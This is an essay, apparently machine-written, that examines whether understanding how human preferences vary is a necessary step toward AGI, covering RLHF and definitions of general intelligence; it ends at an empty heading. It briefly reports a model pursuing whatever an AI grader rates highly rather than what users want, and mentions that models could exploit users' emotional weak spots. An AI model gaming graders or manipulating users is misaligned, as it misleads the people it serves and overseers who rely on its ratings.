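# Is Learning How Preferences Differ Between People a Necessary Step Toward Artificial General Intelligence?

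## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what a system must learn to get there. One proposal is that it must learn how preferences differ between individuals, professions, cultures and political camps, and across domains of life. On this view, a system without that knowledge is not generally intelligent, even if it is very good at mathematics. The proposal concerns what AI systems can do. Whether they will act in people's interest is a separate question, though the two debates share much of their vocabulary.

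*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, illustrates what "style" means in a language model with two replies to someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The blunt reply says to practise the slides a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to get across, and says it is fine to rest. Now suppose two people send that same message. One has lectured for twenty years and wants blunt advice, while the other has never spoken in public and would feel brushed off by it. Each is right about what they want, no single reply is best for both, and the message does not reveal which of them sent it.

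Such differences can require changes in content as well as tone. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives examples. An engineer debugging live software and a student new to programming need different explanations, and a doctor needs different health information than a patient trying to understand a diagnosis does. For contrast, Lambert uses the question of who is president of the United States, where an answer is right or wrong whoever asks.

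A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another, in a given context and at a given time. The context and time matter because the lecturer who wants a push tonight may want sympathy after a bad review next month. Lambert notes that preferences drift with experience, that how a screen displays options affects which one people pick, and that some behavioural economists doubt whether preferences exist. The definition is compatible with that doubt because it requires only a ranking on one occasion.

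A *subgroup* is a set of people who share a trait such as culture, profession or political outlook, and who may share some preferences. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that preferences can still vary meaningfully among people of similar demographic background. Knowing that the sender is a student therefore narrows down what they might prefer but doesn't determine it.

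*Preference understanding* is the ability to predict what a particular person or group would prefer and to identify how that differs from what others prefer. A model can correctly predict a population's overall preferences and still lack this ability. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of a population made up of two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that half the population chooses A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

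*Serving a preference* means acting to satisfy it, and a system can understand a preference without serving it. Gârbacea warns that a model with a detailed grasp of someone's values, biases and emotional weak spots could use that knowledge to manipulate them. An assistant might also know that a user would enjoy hearing a falsehood and decline to tell it. Conversely, an assistant with one fixed, warm manner serves the nervous speaker by luck, without understanding what the speaker prefers. The claim about AGI concerns understanding, so an unsatisfied user is weak evidence for it until someone has ruled out the other explanations.

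### How language models learn from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) put human preferences at the centre of language-model training. Developers start with a model that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. When asked a question, the model may answer and then add unrelated material of the kind that surrounds such sentences on the internet. Developers turn it into an assistant in three steps, following the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

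In the first step, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for this. Writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. So in the second step, the model produces several answers to one request and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI showed between four and nine at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives higher scores to answers people would tend to choose. In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the model trained in the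 first step limits how much the language model can exploit flaws in the scores.

A simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model, usually connects scores to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same request. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

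The formula has no term for the person choosing. This assumes that all annotators share the same preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who supplied a label, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The training record contains only a request, a winning answer and a losing answer, so it doesn't identify the person either. An *averaged preference model* is a reward model or language model that developers fit in this way to everyone's pooled comparisons.

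From annotators' comparisons alone, a reward model that averages over them cannot distinguish disagreement between annotators from indifference. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The best-fitting scores put the direct answer ahead by about 0.4. The scores would be the same if every annotator were close to indifferent and picked the direct answer six times in ten.

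The third step widens the gap. In the ideal solution that Liu and colleagues derive, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If the two answers started out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the model ends up giving the direct answer about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of people preferred it.

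Developers could keep track of who made each judgment, but preference datasets often lack this information. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of labels from crowdworkers and experts, reports that Nvidia's public dataset HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without annotator identities, and that datasets with several annotators per item seldom keep each annotator's labels. For InstructGPT, only one contractor judged most comparisons, to save money, so the data don't show whether another would have disagreed. OpenAI's researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions on what to look for, and the paper acknowledges that the model therefore reflects the researchers' preferences too.

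Models can account for differences between annotators. The smallest change is to give each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the gap between scores. As long as that number is positive, the model can represent annotators who apply one shared ranking with different degrees of care, but not annotators who hold opposite rankings. An *individual preference model* can represent opposite rankings because its predictions depend on which person is judging. The InstructGPT paper suggested the related idea in 2022 of building models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups.

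RLHF is now one part of what Lambert describes as "post-training". Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, rather than from human preferences. The language model was also first trained on text by people who disagree about many things. It may therefore have learned how people differ even if the reward model has no record of its judges.

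### The argument in five premises

Several writers have come close to saying that AGI depends on understanding preferences, but none firmly. The most direct version, from online discussion of AI alignment, is that one could argue AGI may be out of reach until developers have dealt with whose values count, because a truly general intelligence would have to cope with the full variety of human outlooks. The suggestion is made in passing, with no argument for why AGI would require this. It also includes the condition that the system stay benevolent as it adapts, which conflates understanding people's preferences with serving them.

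Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call personalization "one of the next milestones towards artificial super-intelligence" in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, a dataset of simulated conversations for testing whether chatbots pick up what users like. They reason that AI users are growing more numerous and more varied, and that in education, health care or emotional support there is often no single correct answer. But a milestone on one path may not be necessary, because other paths may exist. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) argues that a model that performs well at personalization is more generalizable. If so, skill with preferences would be a good sign of generality, but that would not make it a requirement. Gârbacea, discussing what users are owed, does call personalization necessary, but for serving a varied population, and adds that in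 many uses it simply *is* performance.

Made strict, these suggestions add up to an argument with five premises:

1. General intelligence is competence across the range of tasks people do.
2. Success at many of these tasks depends on what particular people want.
3. People differ too much for an averaged model to suffice.
4. Instructions and questions cannot fill the gap unless the system already understands how people differ.
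5. This understanding does not arrive by itself with other abilities.

Therefore, learning how preferences vary is a necessary step toward AGI.

Premise 1 is close to ordinary usage. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give "an AI that can do everything a human can do" as one common definition of AGI, though they reject the concept. The word "many" in premise 2 matters because if only a handful of tasks depended on what particular people want, a system could fail at all of them and still match people on most tasks.

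In premise 3, "suffice" means suffice for human-level work. People often misjudge one another, so a system can do human-level work without being right about everyone. The premise is true only if an averaged model would make worse errors than a competent person in the same job.

Premise 4 is about *elicitation*, which means finding out what someone prefers by asking them or offering them choices. Under this premise, asking helps, but a system has to know what is worth asking. An assistant can offer the panicking speaker a choice between a blunt and a gentle reply only if it already treats bluntness as something on which people differ. Jiang and colleagues add that, in practice, most users do not tell chatbots their preferences outright.

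Premise 5 is needed to call the understanding a *step*. If the first four premises held and the fifth failed, every AGI would understand how preferences vary, but no developer would have had to do anything in particular to bring that about. The conclusion that someone must work on this ability therefore requires all the premises.

Critics have three main replies. They answer premises 1 and 2 by saying that one can define and build general intelligence in terms of reasoning and learning, without reference to what anyone in particular wants. They answer premise 4 by saying that a capable system can ask, much as Gârbacea recommends for a system unsure whether a user wants a detailed or a concise answer. They answer premise 5 with the *by-product view*, that preference understanding arrives with general capability and needs no separate step. A commenter on the essay *A case for AI alignment being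 difficult* reasons that the best way to capture something hard to specify is often to train on a broader task that necessarily includes it, and that this should hold for values too.

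## Whether definitions of general intelligence include understanding preferences

The word "necessary" in this claim can have several senses. One is necessary by definition, as being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor. If general intelligence means being able to do whatever people can do, and people can often tell what someone else would prefer, then a system that never can is not generally intelligent. No experiment could overturn that conclusion, but anyone can avoid it by defining general intelligence differently.

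A bolder, causal claim is that other abilities, such as language or planning, could not develop in a system with no grasp of what people want. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) cites a related argument by Lake and colleagues (2017) that any human-like learner must start with an intuitive psychology as well as an intuitive physics. That argument is limited to human-like learners, and a machine might learn to plan by another route. One highly capable system with no grasp of preferences would refute the causal claim.

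The word "step" also suggests that preference understanding must come before AGI. A definition can't establish that order, because an ability included in the definition of AGI could be the last to develop. People often call something necessary when they mean that it is very useful. A chatbot that treats every user alike may lose customers to one that doesn't, but its commercial failure would not show that it lacked general intelligence.

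Definitions of AGI bear directly only on whether learning how preferences differ is necessary by definition. Knowing particular people's preferences is different from being able to learn them. A doctor who moves to a new town doesn't know her patients' wishes on the first morning. A month later she knows which of them want to hear their survival figures, but we wouldn't say she has become more intelligent. She thought to ask because she already knew that patients differ on this.

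Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, find the same ambiguity in the word "general". Some researchers use it for a system that developers could train to do any task, and others for a system that already performs many set tasks. A system could be general in the first sense without knowing anything about anyone's preferences. The claim that AGI requires learning how people's preferences differ is much more plausible if it means only that a system must be able to learn this.

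### Understanding without serving

A confidence trickster depends on understanding his victims' preferences, but he uses that understanding against them. He might work out that one target is lonely and wants company, and that her neighbour is vain and wants people to think him shrewd. He then offers her friendship and offers the neighbour a secret investment. If he swapped the two stories, both would probably fail. He satisfies a few of his victims' preferences, for company or flattery, to defeat their much stronger preference for keeping their savings.

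The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, generalises the point by holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and leaves open which are likely. If it is right, no argument from intelligence alone can show that an AGI must serve people's varied preferences. The thesis is still compatible with the claim that an AGI must understand those preferences. Even a system with hostile goals would have reasons to understand the people who might stop it.

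Some philosophers reject the thesis on the grounds that a fully rational being would recognise what is good and act on it. That objection applies here only if the definition of intelligence includes moral insight, and the main definitions of AGI leave it out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists deception and persuasion among the social skills of a general intelligence, while noting that both could be harmful. The trickster would therefore do well on its tests of social skill. The framework treats how well a system's conduct fits human values as a "propensity", something the system tends to do rather than something it can do, and leaves propensities out of its list of abilities.

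### Definitions that rest on learning

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions from psychology and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed reference computer, and every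 additional bit halves the environment's weight. Υ(π), the weighted sum of expected rewards over all environments in E, is the agent's universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

The formula gives low scores to specialized systems. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score close to zero because it does nothing useful in almost any environment except chess. The formula also doesn't refer to particular abilities. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, and write that it is "not the result of having any specific set of capacities".

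Preferences can still enter through the reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices from the results and changes the guess. The same reasoning applies if the coins are replaced by a listener who rewards the replies she likes. An agent can discover her taste as it would a coin's bias, and a second listener with the opposite taste is another environment. If a computer could simulate such listeners, E contains listeners with every possible taste. The ability to learn preferences therefore counts toward universal intelligence, but an agent does not need to know them in advance.

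It may count for very little, however, because people are complicated, and an environment that needs 100 more bits than another to describe carries about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight. An agent could do badly in every environment that contains people and probably lose almost nothing from its score. The weights depend on the choice of reference computer, and one with a detailed model of human beings built in could describe people in few bits. But Legg and Hutter hold that the choice makes little difference among reasonable computers. They also doubt that people themselves would score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses.

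The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the definition does not determine how much weight to give environments containing people, and someone who cares about human work could reasonably give them a lot.

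Preference learning fits more clearly into François Chollet's 2019 definition. As Bakshi summarises it, general intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, the ability to pick up new competencies from minimal experience. If two assistants learn to predict a new client's choices equally well, but one needs five conversations and the other five thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent on that task by this definition. A company's database of past purchases has no intelligence of this kind, however many preferences it records. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, does not involve preferences. The solver infers a rule from a few examples in puzzles on coloured grids, and the correct answer is the same whoever sets the puzzle.

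### Definitions that rest on tasks and work

Other definitions are based on what people do. The best known is "Levels of AGI" (2023), in which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system on how well it performs and the range of tasks it covers. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge systems by what the systems accomplish, regardless of how, and want the test tasks to have real social, economic or artistic value. A system counts as general if it also performs metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills.

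Metacognition means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking, so this condition does not require a model of the user. In practice, it may lead a system to learn about users, because an assistant that recognizes how little it knows about a new client has a reason to ask her questions. But a system could judge its own uncertainty about algebra very well without knowing that clients have different preferences. The requirement that tasks be socially valuable involves preferences more directly, though how much depends on which tasks the testers choose.

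*Defining AI Agents* also covers a 2025 critique by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as "narrow" or "general". They propose five levels instead, based on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered. If generality comes in degrees, understanding preferences might be necessary at the top level but not at a middle one, so the claim that AGI requires it needs to specify a level.

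Google DeepMind's 2026 framework goes further than "Levels of AGI" by listing ten faculties that a general intelligence should have. One is social cognition, which includes *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states such as desires to others and to see that these may differ from one's own. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculating the percentage of people each system outperforms. A system that falls below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and one that lags behind people in any faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

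This framework supports premise 1 better than any other published definition, because a system with no idea of what others want would do badly on social cognition, one of the ten faculties. But social cognition also covers reading faces and tone of voice, following norms, cooperating and negotiating. Depending on how testers combine the results, a system could make up for a poor grasp of desires with strength elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues present the importance of the ten faculties as a hypothesis that still needs testing against performance in real work, and they think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for machines. They also note that good tests of social cognition are scarce. Legg co-authored both this framework and the 2007 definition, which specified no abilities at all. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the 2007 formula was an ideal that nobody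 can compute, while the list of faculties is a practical guide to what to test.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How much understanding of preferences this requires depends on the work, since planning weddings takes far more of it than proving theorems or checking circuit designs. Because the definition covers only "most" work, a system that was bad at working with clients could still qualify if that work made up less than half of the total. But the system must also be "highly autonomous", so it could not rely on a human colleague to find out what each client wants and pass it on as a specification.

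An economic definition also leaves out unpaid work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that such a definition assumes this work is worth less. Someone who looks after an ageing parent at home has to know how that parent likes to eat, wash and spend an afternoon, but a measure of paid work doesn't count this knowledge. OpenAI's definition may therefore understate how much of human competence depends on understanding individuals.

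### A definition with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper divides cognition into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

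Two items relate to preferences. Theory of mind, part of reasoning, is worth 2 points out of 100. Associative memory, part of long-term memory storage, is worth 4: 2 for linking information across text, images and sound, 1 for remembering and applying a user's preferences, and 1 for remembering a procedure. A system that failed only theory of mind and the part on users' preferences would score 97. If it failed the rest of associative memory too, it would score 94.

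On a strict reading, the system is not an AGI because it scores 97 rather than 100, so understanding preferences is necessary by definition. But the same reading makes a sense of rhythm necessary, since keeping a beat is also worth 1 point. An ability is necessary in this sense because it is on the list, regardless of how much else depends on it. On a looser reading, a system that scores 97 is very close to AGI, and understanding preferences hardly matters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total in this way, because a system with 90 points but none for long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores and say that other weights would also be reasonable.

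GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, scored 57 in total, with both points for theory of mind and none of the 4 for associative memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 in total and zero on both items. GPT-5's zero for associative memory is weak evidence that, despite its theory of mind score, it has a specific problem with particular users, because it scored nothing on any part of long-term memory storage. The tests in that area also cover recalling a story, a phone number and a grocery list, and they take place in a new session, after the system has had other experiences. A system that keeps nothing between sessions will forget its user's preferences along with everything else.

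The tests do little to measure whether a system understands how preferences vary. The definition of theory of mind covers desires, but Hendrycks and colleagues' example is about belief. A system must judge whether Mary, who picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. No shopper is likely to know this, so the system can answer correctly without considering how Mary differs from anyone else. To earn the points, a system must also reach human-level accuracy on two existing sets of questions, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other.

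The test of users' preferences does involve an individual, but the user states the preference or corrects the system until it complies. In one example, the user tells the system always to use the Oxford comma, the comma before "and" in a list. The testers then check whether it still does so, unprompted, after a week's worth of other experience. The system has to remember an instruction, recognise when it applies and follow it, but it doesn't have to predict what the user would want in a case the user never mentioned. The test also requires obedience as well as understanding, because a system that remembered the rule but ignored it would fail.

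A third item touches on what people approve of. Hendrycks and colleagues count a basic sense of right and wrong as common sense, and one of their questions is whether people would *typically* get angry at someone who had committed an act of extreme cruelty for fun. An averaged preference model could answer that, because nearly everyone agrees. They also acknowledge as limitations that their examples are specific to English and that those on culture centre on the United States. A system could score 100 while knowing very little about how tastes differ between countries.

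A test of how preferences vary could show a system several choices made by each of two people, then ask it to predict each person's answer to a new question on which they differ. A system that predicted the same answer for both would get at least one wrong. None of the examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give for theory of mind or for remembering users' preferences takes this form.

Their scores also describe models from 2023 and 2025. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its figures for a frontier model from their table. The 57 applies to GPT-5, not to the systems of late 2026, some of which may well remember users better.

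*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection to scores of any date, which is that tests that work for people may not measure the same thing in machines. A person who answers the question about the mouldy crisps can usually keep track of what others know in daily life, but a language model might have learned the pattern of such questions from text. In research that Bakshi reviews, GPT-4 models performed at or above human level on most tasks in a broad set of standard tests, but language models did substantially worse when researchers deliberately reworded the questions. GPT-5's full marks for theory of mind are therefore some evidence that it can reason about other minds, but much weaker evidence that it can tell one user's tastes from another's.

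### Whether intelligence has a single measure

All of these definitions assume that it makes sense to call one system more generally intelligent than another. There is some basis for this among people. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists' debate. The correlation need not carry over to machines, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 out of 10 in long-term memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a well-educated adult. A machine that reasons well therefore may not understand preferences.

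*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions on whether intelligence has a common measure. *Intelligence realists* think intelligence is a single, universal capacity, so researchers can compare all systems on one scale. *Intelligence pluralists* think there are many capacities, each tied to its own context, with no common scale. A pluralist would object that general intelligence doesn't exist, so nothing can be necessary for it.

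Pluralists cite desert ants as one example. An ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists argue that ranking these ways of navigating makes little sense because each is best in its own surroundings. Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and differ only in how they solve it. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the description human observers impose.

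A drawback of pluralism, as Oldenburg and colleagues explain, is that if every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

The dispute also reveals a tension within the five-premise argument. Premise 1 requires general intelligence to be a meaningful notion, which fits the realist view. Premise 5 requires preference understanding to be separate enough from other abilities that a system won't acquire it along with them, which fits the pluralist view. A strict realist would expect a system that is good at inference in general to be good at inferring tastes, just as an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework learns about a listener the same way it learns about a coin. Both premises can hold only on an intermediate view, in which general intelligence is a collection of partly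 separate abilities. Anyone who defends the claim has to adopt this view, which is respectable and close to the one behind the lists from Google DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues.

A more modest answer to the objection from pluralism doesn't require a universal scale. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system general is meaningless without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much time and computing power are allowed. Majumdar adds that "human-level" doesn't specify these things, because individuals and cultures differ so much. Once someone specifies them, the question of whether a system must understand preferences has a definite answer for those tasks, even if intelligence itself has no single measure.

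Choosing which tasks an AGI must do is a judgment about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI rests on what some group of people finds valuable, as OpenAI's rests on economic output. That alone doesn't require an AGI to understand values, just as a decathlete can win without knowing anything about the values that influenced the choice of events. A definition requires that understanding only if its tasks include some that nobody can do well without understanding what particular people want.

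Under one of Majumdar's measures, whether general intelligence requires understanding preferences depends on how many tasks involve them. The measure sets a share of tasks that a system may fail and is based on the level of performance the system reaches on all the others. If that share is 10%, consider a system that does everything perfectly except tasks that depend on an individual's preferences, all of which it fails. The system passes if those tasks are 5% of the total, which makes understanding preferences unnecessary by definition, but it fails if they are 15%.

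## Tasks whose success depends on what particular people want

Nobody has counted how many human tasks depend on the preferences of a particular person or group, and the total would vary with how loosely one defines "depend". To identify such tasks, it helps to ask what determines whether the work succeeded.

In *fixed-answer tasks*, such as proving a theorem or finding the broken component in a circuit, nobody's wishes affect whether the work is right. A proof is correct if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, even if the person who paid for it hoped for the opposite result.

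A legal brief succeeds or fails largely by *shared standards*. Courts publish rules on length, deadlines and citation, and judges expect an argument that fits existing law. These rules reflect what the people who made them wanted, but a lawyer can look them up, and they are the same for everyone who files in that court. Tax returns and copy-editing to a newspaper's house style also have shared standards.

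A wedding speech is a *personal task*, because its success depends on the couple and their guests. A joke about the groom's first marriage may delight one family and upset another, and a handbook on speeches won't help the speaker predict how a particular family will react.

Many jobs combine all of these. In kitchen design, physics determines whether the floor can carry a stone worktop, building regulations limit where the gas hob can go, and the owner's preferences determine whether the cook should face the wall or the guests. A safe and legal design can still fail the person who cooks in it. Even the legal brief depends partly on what the client wants, since one client wants to set a precedent and another wants the dispute over by Christmas.

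Gârbacea makes a similar distinction for chatbots. Tone, format and technical level may vary between users, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same whatever a user prefers. She would allow personalization on value-laden and emotionally charged topics only with safeguards such as user control. Her framework is about what developers should personalize, but it also shows that one task can have both fixed and user-dependent parts, such as a diagnosis and the best way to explain it to a particular patient.

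Premise 2 concerns what *particular* people want, so only personal tasks and the personal parts of other tasks support it. To meet a shared standard, a system has to know what people in general expect, which an averaged preference model can learn.

### "Alignment is capability"

An online essay titled "Alignment is capability" argues that understanding people is part of what makes a model capable. Its argument has three steps:

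1. Nearly every task that people give a model carries human assumptions.
2. A model that misses those assumptions is not maximally useful.
3. A model that is not maximally useful is not AGI.

The claim that nearly every task carries human assumptions is true if "assumptions" covers everything people leave unsaid. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight to Paris assumes it will choose the Paris in France over the one in Texas, and that it won't pick a route with four changes to save a few euros. Even someone who asks for a proof assumes the model won't quietly alter the statement to make it easier. But nearly everyone who makes these requests shares these assumptions, so a model could learn them from pooled data. Pooled data would help less in predicting whether this traveller would leave at five in the morning to save €80, because travellers disagree about that. The essay's claim therefore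 supports the need to understand people in general much more strongly than the need to learn how they differ.

A model is usually less useful when it misjudges what people want. Mumford (2026) argues in *AIs and Humans with Agency* that an AI that takes over an employee's job will have to plan with colleagues and read their desires and emotions. In one experiment he describes, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to make enough money to keep going and to meet employees' requests where it could. One employee jokingly asked for a one-inch cube of solid tungsten. Claude assumed that many employees would want such things, ordered a supply, and emptied its account when the cubes didn't sell.

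Claude took one person's request as a guide to everyone's taste. This was a mistake about how preferences vary within a group, the kind of understanding at issue in premise 2. However, ordinary caution would have limited the damage just as well. A shopkeeper who knew nothing about engineers' tastes could have ordered one cube and waited to see whether anyone else asked for one. The experiment also predates the models of late 2026.

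Complaints about newer models are similar. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He reports that most users' feedback has been negative. This is one commentator's impression. Mowshowitz also finds that Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, so some of its failures may come from pursuing high ratings rather than from misunderstanding the user.

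Mowshowitz nonetheless credits Astra with "very high intelligence". He thinks it lacks wisdom but is highly useful to people who can set up their work so that wisdom isn't needed. In practice, he therefore rejects the essay's inference from "not maximally useful" to "not AGI", or at least treats usefulness and intelligence as separate.

That step is the weakest part of the argument. No person is maximally useful. A good doctor sometimes misjudges how much a patient wants to know, and she is still generally intelligent. Usefulness also depends on things other than ability. A model that costs $10,000 per answer is of little use to most people, and cutting the price to a cent would make it far more useful but no more intelligent.

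A more careful version would compare the model with a competent person. If a model does worse than such a person at a large share of tasks because it misses what that person would notice, then it doesn't match people across most tasks and is not AGI. This inference is valid, but it needs evidence that the share is large and that models miss more than people do. Those are premises 2 and 3 of the five-premise argument, so the essay relies on them and can't establish them.

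The essay's title also claims more than its steps could show, because "alignment" normally covers serving preferences as well as understanding them.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest counterexamples to the idea that nearly every task depends on people's wishes. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a formalization of the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. The formalization is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

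In the same month, as Andreas Maier reported, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, but their hopes had no bearing on whether the proof was correct.

AI systems have also done well outside mathematics at learning unfamiliar tasks that don't depend on anyone's preferences, which makes it harder to defend premise 2 by calling mathematics an exception. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test in which a model has to work out the mechanics of unfamiliar game environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels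 it used fewer actions than the median person. This kind of learning is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and GPT-6 Astra reached a human level at it on these tasks.

These results show that some of the hardest intellectual tasks don't depend on what particular people want. But language models may have learned from their training text how people differ, even if a proof doesn't require it, so the results don't establish that a system can be highly capable while knowing nothing about people.

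The usual reply is that the proofs show depth in fields where a computer can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. In their trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers by frontier agents.

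METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works well for code and mathematics, but nobody can quickly supply a reward for choosing a new research direction.

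This reply limits what the proofs show, because a system could prove every theorem people give it and still do badly at most human work. Someone also has to choose the theorems. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes this point about "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure with a number. People can delegate these tasks to AI, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth increasing and why.

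However, a task can be open-ended without depending on what particular people want. Engineers can't easily check today whether a dam will last 200 years, but the answer has nothing to do with anyone's wishes. Personal tasks can also be easy to check, since a client can simply say whether she likes her new kitchen. Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. That gap would support premise 2 only if the second group were hard to check because their success depends on particular people. METR's staff may have rejected the evaluations because they wanted something else, but they may equally have found technical flaws that would have spoiled the evaluations for anybody.

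Models also have weaknesses unrelated to preferences. Kelly and colleagues built a test of 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four related ones. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly, but on average got all four right in only 85.8% of families. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers. So when a model that excels at mathematics does worse than people at other tasks, a poor grasp of preferences is only one possible cause.

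### Research judgement

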